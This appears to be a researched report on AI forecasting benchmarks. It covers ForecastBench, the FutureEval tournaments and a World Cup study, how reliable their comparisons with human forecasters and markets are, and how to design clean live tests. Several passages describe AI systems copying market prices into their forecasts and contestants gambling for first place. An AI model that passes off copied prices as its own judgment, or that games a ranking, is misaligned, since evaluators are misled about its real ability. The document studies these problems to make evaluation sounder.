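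| Benchmark | Source of questions | Time from forecast to outcome | Search allowed | Prices visible | Human comparison | Remaining leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Half from public datasets, half from four forecasting platforms | 7 days to 10 years for dataset questions; until resolution for market questions | Tournament: yes. Baseline: no | Tournament: in the prompt. Baseline: no | Superforecasters and the public, both from 2024 | Copied prices, from the prompt or looked up |
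| FutureEval tournaments | New questions and some from the main Metaculus site | Days to a few months | Yes | Professionals' forecasts hidden; other odds through search | Ten professionals, on about 100 questions a season | Odds found through search, possibly including the Metaculus crowd's forecast |
| Prophet Arena | Kalshi markets | Until the market settles | Another model searches for them | In the prompt | The market price | Copied prices |
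| FutureX | 195 websites | About a week | Yes, for systems with search tools | Through search | Financial analysts, on company results | Odds found through search |
| World Cup benchmark | 104 football matches | About a day | Yes | Through search | Betting odds | Copied odds |

None of the five benchmarks fully prevents copying in a test that allows search. FutureX agents, unlike those in the other four, give a single answer instead of a probability, so researchers can't calculate a Brier score or test whether a forecast adds any information to the crowd price.

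### ForecastBench's questions and leaderboards

Software generates ForecastBench's dataset questions from templates and public data, such as economic statistics, share prices, records of armed conflict and Wikipedia. Its market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. A forecaster gives one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question. In the original design (ForecastBench, 2025), dataset forecasts covered eight points between 7 days and 10 years ahead.

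Nobody can score the ten-year forecasts from the first round until 2034. In April 2026, Good Judgment pointed out that only a fraction of the questions had resolved, mostly dataset questions and short-term ones. The leaderboard therefore shows very little about long-range forecasting so far.

The overall score gives market and dataset questions equal weight, however many of each have resolved. Dominus found that the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count as much as their 521 resolved dataset questions. A few surprising outcomes on market questions can therefore change the overall ranking.

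Dataset questions have no crowd forecast to copy, so they are a useful check on the market questions. But they also suit AI systems, which can quickly look up a lot of data and calculate how often similar changes happened before. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions a better test in some ways, because they often require judgment about one-off events. Good Judgment replies that some market questions are much like dataset questions. One was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from climate data.

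A new system first appears on a preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 of its forecasts have resolved. This leaderboard ranks systems on dataset questions alone. The system joins the Tournament leaderboard after 50 days. According to Dominus, the institute chose this wait after studying how quickly rankings settle. After 50 days, about 70% of the systems in the top quarter for market questions kept their place there, so the wait reduces the effect of luck without removing it.

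Early rankings can change quickly. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, but Good Judgment reported that only one was still above them in mid-April. By July, 17 entries ranked above them. The Forecasting Research Institute expected many of these entries to stay ahead on dataset questions because its analysis suggested that the early results were fairly stable.

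The Baseline leaderboard is the only one that tests models without the crowd price. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire this leaderboard. Unless it publishes a replacement, ForecastBench will have no ranking for market questions where the organisers withhold the price.

### What outside teams have to disclose

ForecastBench publishes outside teams' forecasts a day after submission and starts resolving them after 14 days, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. Anyone can therefore download the forecasts before most of the outcomes are known, which makes the forecasts hard to change afterwards.

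The record shows what a system forecast and when, but not how it produced the forecast. Teams may use any method based on language models, and they don't have to publish their code. Some of the highest-ranked entries are anonymous.

Even named teams only outline their methods. Cassi, the highest-ranked system in July 2026, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of this method doesn't mention how Cassi uses crowd prices.

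FutureEval has stricter rules. Metaculus bans human involvement in the forecasts and requires each bot to post its reasoning. Bot makers must also be willing to share their code or a description of it, and to let Metaculus staff inspect it. These rules make copying easier to detect, although a bot's posted reasoning may leave out something that influenced its forecast.

### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

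In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. For each leading system, it had tested the hypothesis that the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. A low p-value would have been evidence against parity.

| System | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 0.41 |
| xAI, two entries | 0.16 and 0.15 |
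| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

None of these p-values is below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting equal accuracy. But failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there isn't one, especially with few questions. The institute acknowledged that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially and that its results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

The uncertainty is particularly large on market questions, where Cassi ranked above the superforecasters. In August, Dominus put Cassi's lead at 0.0047 on the adjusted Brier score. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the published confidence intervals imply a margin of error of about 0.024 on that lead, which is five times the lead and more than the superforecasters' advantage over the market.

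Cassi was also the best of many entries, so its score probably includes some luck. Testing it on new questions would remove this advantage.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the announcement a week later. It mainly complained that the institute compared human forecasts from a single round in July 2024 with AI systems that keep improving. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and made few updates, although earlier research had found that teams forecast better than individuals.

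In its April article, Good Judgment added that the superforecasters had faced many questions under severe time pressure. An average of about eight people forecast each question, compared with at least 16 in a basic client project. These conditions may have made the human scores worse than superforecasters could achieve. The comparison is still useful, but only for superforecasters working quickly and mostly alone.

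The humans and the newer systems answered different questions, which matters more than the age of the forecasts. ForecastBench compares them by measuring how far each beat the crowd price. This is fair if the crowd was about equally accurate in both periods. The newer systems had a harder crowd price to beat than the superforecasters did if traders became more accurate after 2024, perhaps by using AI themselves, and an easier one if the later questions attracted less careful traders. A comparison on the same questions at the same time would not need the assumption that the crowd was equally accurate.

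Good Judgment's other main objection was that nobody had checked whether the top systems were forecasting independently or reusing market prices. The institute had earlier reported that GPT-4.5 copied prices, but its July announcement didn't mention this. The objection is reasonable, though the superforecasters had seen crowd prices too. By May 2026, AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions, which copying prices can't explain.

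Good Judgment contrasted ForecastBench with Metaculus's tournaments, where it said professionals had led the AI systems "by a large margin". That was true of most seasons up to mid-2025, but in spring 2026 the lead was too small to distinguish from luck.

The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, but no results appear to have come out by early December. On November 19, Alexander still cited the July announcement when he wrote that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance. The new round would replace the old forecasts, but it would fully answer Good Judgment's objections only if the superforecasters could also work in teams and update their answers.

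### Why the superforecasters' score fell

The superforecasters' published Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 only because the market's average Brier score, which ForecastBench adds to the adjusted score, had risen. Dominus gives the figures needed to reproduce both indexes:

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Market's average Brier score | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
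| Sum | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The market's average rose because the market did worse on newly resolved questions. Those questions may have been harder, or the traders may have been less accurate. Either way, the change is not evidence about the superforecasters, who had answered a different set of questions two years earlier.

The same step affects how large a lead looks. In April, the best AI system had an index of 75.8 on market questions, 4.5 points below the superforecasters' index. Good Judgment converted both indexes back to Brier scores and wrote that the AI's error was about 50% larger. With August's market average and the same adjusted scores, the AI's error would have been only 33% larger and the gap between the indexes would have been 3.8 points, with no change in either side's forecasts.

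The superforecasters' actual Brier score was about 0.083 on the market questions they answered. Good Judgment's converted figure of 0.039 estimates how they would have scored on ForecastBench's wider pool of questions, which were easier, judging by the accuracy of market forecasts.

### How FutureEval compares bots with professionals

Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes a benchmark with three parts: a ranking of major models that all use one fixed prompt, tournaments for bots that other people have built, and human forecasts for comparison. The fixed-prompt models get current news, and Metaculus combines five forecasts from each. ForecastBench's Baseline models get neither advantage, so a model can rank differently on the two benchmarks.

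In the tournaments, Metaculus has a team of professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots. Metaculus compares the two teams with a head-to-head score:

Score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for the outcome / professionals' probability for the outcome)

If the bots gave an event a 60% chance, the professionals gave it 75%, and it happens, the score is 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or about −22. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

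| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

The April–June 2025 result comes from 93 questions and the spring 2026 result from 99. The table's interval for summer 2026 follows from the two-sided p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. It is wider than the spring interval, so summer's smaller gap is not stronger evidence that the teams were equal. The change from spring to summer could also easily be luck (p = 0.784).

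The improvement since mid-2025 is much clearer, because the intervals for that season and for spring 2026 are far apart. If all the questions had been yes-or-no, a score of −20.03 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −1.25 would mean about 1% less.

Averages on this scale remain noisy because the score heavily penalises confident mistakes. If the professionals give an event a 10% chance, the bots give it 1%, and it happens, the bots lose 230 points on that question. Over 99 questions, this result lowers their average by 2.3 points, almost twice the gap in spring 2026. In that season, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger.

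Metaculus chooses its AI team by ranking the bots on questions that the professionals don't answer. It then compares the top ten with the professionals on questions that both groups answer. A bot that made the team by luck is no more likely than the others to be lucky on those questions. This is a better safeguard than picking the top entry on a leaderboard and comparing its score on the same questions with a human standard.

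Which bots are on the team also affects how strong AI looks. According to Wilson, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals in summer 2026, while a team of the top ten bots scored −0.26. Individually, four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot, down from nine the season before.

The professionals had some advantages that ForecastBench's superforecasters lacked. The professionals had three days for each question, could see each other's forecasts and could discuss them in comments. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes, so they could use news that a professional who forecast early might have missed. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that the professionals also use language models. The comparison is therefore between AI working alone and skilled people who may have AI help.

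Some of the tournament's remaining problems are unrelated to leaks. In spring 2026, the bots trailed human forecasters by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions but led by 3.47 on numerical ones, though both samples were small. Bots can submit very detailed probability curves through software, while people must draw theirs on a screen. Some bot makers raised their scores by putting all the probability on whole numbers when the answer had to be one. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices the problem. Its software also rejects some extremely bad numerical forecasts, which protects bots from their worst mistakes.

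### Whether FutureEval bots can see a crowd forecast

Metaculus keeps its tournament for professional forecasters private, so bots can't copy those forecasts. It also hides the bots' forecasts, and the prompt for its own bots doesn't include a crowd forecast.

The community forecast, made by ordinary Metaculus users, is harder to keep from the bots. In the 2024 tournament, Metaculus hid it during the 24 hours bots had to answer each question. By spring 2026, bots had only an hour and a half. In its account of that season, Metaculus describes how it hid the professionals' and bots' forecasts, but doesn't say whether bots could find a community forecast elsewhere on the site.

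Bots in Metaculus tournaments might be able to find crowd forecasts, because Metaculus takes some tournament questions from its main site and allows bots to search the web. If people had already been forecasting on the original question, a bot could look for its page. Metaculus often hides the community forecast for a while after a question opens on the main site, which would protect questions that opened in both places at about the same time. Older questions would be more exposed, and a bot could still find odds for the same event on another platform.

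Copying the crowd matters most when Metaculus compares bots with the community forecast itself. The comparison with professionals is safer because copying the crowd would not show a bot the professionals' own judgments, though it could still help a weak bot.

### Four AI systems and the betting market at the World Cup

Between June 11 and July 19, 2026, Ding and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok to forecast all 104 World Cup matches. Each system searched the web about 24 hours before each match and gave separate probabilities for a win by each team and for a draw after 90 minutes. The researchers compared these probabilities with bookmakers' odds, after removing the bookmakers' profit margin.

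The researchers added up the squared errors for all three possible results. A forecast that gives each result a probability of one third would score 0.667 on this scale, so the scores below can't be compared with the Brier scores for yes-or-no questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Correlation-free measure: log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Betting market | 0.4688 | 0.807 |
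| Claude | 0.4705 | 0.806 |
| Grok | 0.4706 | 0.803 |
| ChatGPT | 0.4729 | 0.814 |
| Gemini | 0.4828 | 0.820 |

Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual result. It is unrelated to the correlations discussed below.

No AI system beat the market's Brier score over the whole tournament, but the margins were tiny, with Claude only 0.0017 behind. If the difference between two forecasters' scores on a single match has a standard deviation of 0.05, the average difference over 104 matches has a standard error of about 0.005, three times Claude's gap. Claude and Grok were slightly ahead of the market on log loss.

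Ding and colleagues write that the market also had the best Brier score within each stage of the tournament, but their figures contradict this. Gemini scored 0.485 in the group stage, compared with 0.486 for the market. In the knockout stage, Grok, Claude and ChatGPT scored between 0.425 and 0.429, compared with 0.431 for the market. The results support a tie between the market and the better AI systems.

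Even a tie with the bookmakers may overstate the AI systems' forecasting ability. The odds for the knockout matches were opening odds, which bookmakers publish when betting on a match begins, so the systems could use later team news and newer odds. A fairer comparison would have used odds from the time of each forecast.

The systems' forecasts were also very close to the market's. Their probabilities for a win by the first-named team correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the odds, and all four systems favoured the same result in 92% of matches. Ding and colleagues conclude that the systems were mostly repeating the market price with small changes. All of Claude's forecasts and 92% of ChatGPT's mentioned the odds, which supports this. Only 12% of Gemini's did, but its probabilities were still close to the market's, either because it used the odds without mentioning them or because the same football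 news led it to similar probabilities.

Each system also placed imaginary bets of up to $100 per match. Claude bet against the market's favourite 58% of the time and lost 18% of the money it staked. Grok almost always backed the favourite and made a 10% profit, about the same as betting $100 on the favourite in every match. Favourites won unusually often in this tournament, so the profits are poor evidence of forecasting skill.

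## How to run a clean test on events that have not happened

A live test keeps out later news, but a researcher can still spoil it by changing the system partway through or by dropping inconvenient questions once the outcomes are known. Many of the safeguards below come from Metaculus's tournaments or from *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), which describes a benchmark on Polymarket questions.

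### A protocol for a live test

1. Write the questions and their resolution rules before any system sees them, and set a date for scoring. Every possible answer should be known by that date. Otherwise the first results will come mostly from questions that resolved early, which tend to be yes. Foresight Arena leaves unresolved markets out of its scores, so it can have this problem. The rules should name the source that settles each question, because wrong resolutions change which forecasts score best. Paleka and colleagues work out an example using the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome as the score. If 2% of resolutions are wrong and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster does better by never going below 3.8% or above 96.2%, whatever it believes.

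2. Write down the main comparison and the number of questions in advance. A researcher who tries many comparisons will probably find one that looks good by luck. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) made five predictions before comparing ways of organising AI agents on 100 resolved Polymarket questions. They reported the two predictions that failed along with the three that held.

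3. Fix the system's version, including the model, prompts, search tools and settings. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains that outside developers could update their bots during the season, while Metaculus left its own bots unchanged. An outside bot's score may therefore be an average over several different systems. In a controlled test, an improved version should count as a new entry.

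4. Lodge the forecasts before the deadline in a form that nobody can change. In Foresight Arena, each system combines its forecasts with a secret random number and calculates a hash, a short code that would be different if any forecast changed. It publishes the hash before the deadline and reveals the forecasts and the number afterwards, so anyone can recalculate the code. Without the secret number, a rival could discover a forecast on a single question by calculating the hash of all 10,001 permitted probabilities.

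5. Record the crowd price at the moment of forecasting, so that neither the forecaster nor the market has later news. Foresight Arena stores the midpoint between Polymarket's buying and selling prices at the deadline, and its sample agent starts work in the last ten minutes.

6. Save every search query and the full text of every page the system reads. The researcher can then check whether it found betting odds, and what led it to a bad forecast. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, bot makers often report that their bots mistake an open question for one that has already resolved and give a nearly certain answer.

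7. Remove questions that were already settled in fact. A company may announce a merger several days before the platform resolves the question about it, and a system with search can simply look up the answer. Someone who hasn't seen the forecasts should check whether a public source had settled each question before the deadline. If so, the question has to go for every entry, not only for the system that found the source.

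8. Publish every entry, including failed runs and annulled questions. A hash proves when a team made a forecast, but the team could enter twenty systems under different names and later advertise the best one. Missing forecasts can also mislead. In spring 2026, two bots had average scores high enough for the top five, but they had answered only 51 and 137 of the 297 scored questions. Metaculus ranks bots by total score, which gives them a reason to answer everything.

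### Testing with the price, without it, and the price alone

To separate the system's own judgment from the market's, the researcher can run the system twice on every question, once with the crowd price in the prompt and once without it. The two runs should start close together, in random order, and share no memory. A third entry submits the supplied price unchanged.

Each condition needs several runs per question. Alur and colleagues found that single runs of their forecaster were unstable because it could miss an important page or rely on the wrong historical frequency. Averaging the runs reduces this noise.

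A researcher who can run only one condition per question could assign it at random, but this takes many more questions than running both conditions on every question. Suppose single Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, while the difference between the two conditions on the same question has a standard deviation of 0.15. Random assignment would then need about seven times as many questions for the same precision.

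The comparisons support different claims:

| Comparison | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Price withheld, against the price alone | The system forecasts better than the market from other sources, provided it did not find the odds elsewhere |
| Price supplied, against the price alone | Someone who already has the price gets a better forecast by using the system |
| Price supplied, against price withheld | Seeing the price helps the system, which may still do worse than the price |
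| A blend of the price-withheld forecast and the price, against the price alone | The forecast adds something to the price |

In the price-withheld condition, the researcher should block market websites and check the saved pages for odds that got through. The main result should include all the runs, even those with odds in their pages. Odds are most likely to turn up for heavily reported events, so dropping those runs from one condition would leave the two conditions with different questions. A second analysis can drop the affected questions from all three entries.

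The test should also include questions that no market covers, such as whether a town council will approve a housing plan. For these, it is useful to compare the AI's forecasts with those of people who answer at the same time with the same access to news. Comparing them with a simple rule based on how often similar events happened before takes less work.

Results also depend on the mix of topics. Karger and colleagues counted 6,402 ForecastBench questions, and Paleka and colleagues reproduce their count. In it, just over half the questions came from a single database of armed conflicts, and about half of the 914 Polymarket questions were about sport. A system could do well on either set and still be poor at forecasting business or politics, so researchers should report scores by topic.

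### How many questions a test needs

The required number depends on how much the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores varies from question to question. If σ is the standard deviation of this difference and δ is the true average difference, the number of independent questions is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/δ)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If σ is 0.15 and δ is 0.01, n is 42², or 1,764.

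Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's calculations in *Foresight Arena* show where a standard deviation of 0.15 could come from. If an event has true probability q, the difference between the scores of a forecast f and a price c has a standard deviation of

2 × |f − c| × √(q(1 − q))

The difference between a forecaster's Brier score and the market's has a standard deviation of 0.15 per question when the event has a 50% chance of happening and the forecast is 15 percentage points from the market price. With that standard deviation, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 1,392 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a forecaster whose average score is 0.01 better than the market's. A two-sided test would need more questions.

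The smaller a forecaster's correction to the crowd price, the more questions a test needs to verify it. Suppose every event has a true chance of 50% and the forecaster always predicts 50%. The test needs 784 questions to detect that the forecaster is more accurate than the price if the price is always off by 10 points, and 3,136 if it is always off by 5.

Showing that a system is as good as the market requires a different test, in which the researcher chooses a margin in advance and shows that the difference in accuracy is smaller than that margin. With a margin of 0.01 and the same standard deviation, this requires about 1,930 independent questions if the system and the market are equally accurate.

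Questions are often related, however. Five questions about interest rates may all depend on the same inflation report. If the questions come in groups of m and the score differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, the researcher has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the questions come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the number needed rises by a factor of 2.2, from 1,764 to about 3,880. With a correlation of 1, each group would count as only one question, and the test would need 8,820 questions.

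Most contests offer far fewer questions than this. Metaculus runs three main bot tournaments a year with 300 to 500 questions each, so collecting 3,880 would take between two and a half and four and a half years. After 297 questions in spring 2026, Metaculus still could not clearly separate any of the top ten bots from the others. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a recent Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions in which two people finished ahead of an AI system. With a standard deviation of 0.15, a test of that size would usually miss any difference below about 0.06.

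The analysis also has to account for related questions. Li and colleagues compared pairs of models using a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing questions at random from the test thousands of times, with repeats, and recalculating the average difference between the models each time. If questions are related, the researcher should draw whole groups of them, as *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) did for forecasts on the same event. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight. This made little difference in spring 2026. Without the weights, the top ten bots would have been the same, with only eighth and tenth place swapped.

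### Why one election can decide a ranking

In September 2024, many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election. Paleka and colleagues give the example of whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments. A careful forecaster would have estimated the chance under each winner and averaged the two. Someone who assumed that one candidate would win had a good chance of beating that forecaster on nearly every such question at once.

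They illustrate this with biased coins, which can stand for an election between two equally likely winners. Suppose each policy question has a two-thirds chance of resolving yes if party A wins and a one-third chance if party B wins. These are the expected Brier scores (lower is better):

| Forecast on every question | If party A wins | If party B wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67%, assuming that A wins | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
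| 33%, assuming that B wins | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| 50%, allowing for both | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The forecaster who answers 50% has the best average score but will almost never win a large contest against the other two. Adding more questions about the same election makes a win even less likely, because luck is then less likely to overturn the lead of whoever guessed the winner.

If only first place earns a prize, a contestant may have a reason to gamble. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted trying to "maximize my probability of winning" instead of making each answer as accurate as possible. The winner also looked for predictions that few competitors shared. An organiser can reduce this incentive by paying for points instead of rank.

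It is unclear whether AI systems gamble in this way, and Paleka and colleagues doubt that current models are consistent enough to do it. But even if no model gambles on purpose, developers may enter many models with different political leanings. The models that happened to expect the actual winner will then rank highest, and their scores will overstate how well they will do next time.

Testing in several separate periods helps. If the example ran three times with three different toss-up elections, a gambler could expect to beat the 50% forecaster overall only by guessing all three winners, a one in eight chance. Two right guesses and one wrong one would give an average of 0.259. The forecast dates also have to be separate. If a system made its forecasts for 2025, 2026 and 2027 all in September 2024, the same election could affect all three periods.

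### Short rounds and matching the crowd

Metaculus's two-week MiniBench rounds give quick feedback on short-range forecasts. But each has about 60 questions, and under the earlier assumptions one round would usually be too small to detect a Brier score difference below 0.054. Reaching 1,764 questions would take 30 rounds, or more than a year. Metaculus also expects the automated questions to add some noise.

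In a Metaculus survey, 54% of participants found MiniBench valuable for improving their bots. Nobody appears to have published a figure for how well a bot's MiniBench results predict its rank over a full season.

Developers can get even faster feedback by comparing forecasts with the crowd's current forecast instead of waiting for outcomes. Metaculus chose a prompt for GPT-4.1 this way. The prompt did better than the standard one when scored against the Metaculus community's forecasts, but in the live tournament of autumn 2025 it averaged 2.76 points per question over about 350 questions, while the standard prompt averaged 4.71. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that learning to agree with a crowd can make a forecaster worse at predicting events.

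### Checking forecasts for contradictions

Consistency checks need no outcomes at all. If a system gives an event a 50% chance and gives a 60% chance that it won't happen, at least one answer must be wrong. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues measure the size of a contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a is the probability that the event happens and b the probability that it doesn't, the profit on their scale is

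−2 × ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

This is zero when a and b add up to 1, and about 0.01 for the answers of 50% and 60%.

The researchers applied ten kinds of consistency check to forecasters built from 2024 models. The less consistent forecasters tended to have worse Brier scores. The correlation was 0.85 for one measure of inconsistency on questions from forecasting platforms, and 0.49 for another on questions written from news. Some individual checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, had correlations above 0.9.

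These results come from questions that resolved after the models' training cutoffs, not from a live test. The comparison included only about a dozen forecasters, ranging from a small Llama model to OpenAI's o1-preview. Much of the correlation may reflect that stronger models are better at both logic and forecasting. In that case, it would not help a developer choose between two strong systems.

Making a forecaster more consistent did not make it more accurate. The researchers built a version that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions between related questions. It improved on the consistency checks they had designed it to pass, but not on other checks or on its Brier score. Consistency may also be less useful for ranking newer models, because Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the models they tested were already reliable on such checks.

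A system can pass some checks without knowing anything. Always answering 50% satisfies the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and copying prices from a consistent market would satisfy many other rules. The checks are most useful for finding errors in long-range forecasts. The researchers released 3,000 checks for questions that resolve by 2028, and a developer can run them years before anyone can calculate a Brier score.

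### Trading for profit

Paleka and colleagues recommend live trading as a final test of a forecasting system. One clear advantage over a leaderboard is that copying the market price earns nothing, because a forecast that matches the price gives no reason to trade.

Profit does not measure accuracy, though. Gu and colleagues analyse a rule that, for a yes-or-no question, buys 2(f − c) contracts at price c, or sells them if the number is negative. Ignoring fees and any effect of the trade on the price, the profit is

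2(f − c)(o − c) = [(c − o)² − (f − o)²] + (f − c)²

The part in square brackets is the forecaster's Brier lead over the price. The other part is never negative, so a forecaster can be less accurate than the price and still make money. Over a set of questions, this rule makes a profit exactly when blending some of the forecast into the price would have improved on the price alone. Profit is therefore closer to a test of whether the forecast adds information to the price than to a test of accuracy.

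For example, suppose the price is 50%, the forecast is 90% and the true chance is 60%. The price is much closer to the truth, but buying a contract at 50 cents earns 10 cents on average.

A forecaster can also be more accurate than the market and still lose money by betting badly. In another of Gu and colleagues' examples, the market gives three outcomes chances of 10%, 89% and 1%, while the forecaster gives them 61%, 39% and 0%. The true chances are 5%, 10% and 85%. The forecaster has the better expected Brier score, but if it bets only on the first outcome, where it disagrees most with the market, it pays 10 cents for a contract worth 5 cents on average.

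They then simulated trades using 94,453 forecasts by 18 models on Kalshi and Polymarket. One version of GPT-5.5 was slightly less accurate than the market, though the difference could have been luck. It still made a return of 16.8% with the rule above and 11.7% with a similar rule based on the logarithmic score. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, switching from bets on the largest disagreements to the Brier-based rule raised the return by about 30 percentage points with the same forecasts. The simulation assumed that trades did not move prices, and one of the researchers works at Kalshi.

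*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) also kept the forecaster fixed and found that choosing bets more selectively and limiting risk improved trading results. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a simple rule based on recent price movements made a profit, while an agent using the small model GPT-4.1 nano lost money. The rule did not forecast any events, and most of its profit came from one volatile period in Bitcoin markets.

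The choice of market also affects the result. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a 57-day trial in which six AI models traded with real money. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi, but the average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%. With a gap that large, neither result is a good guide to how well the models forecast. Trading also can't test a system on questions that have no market.
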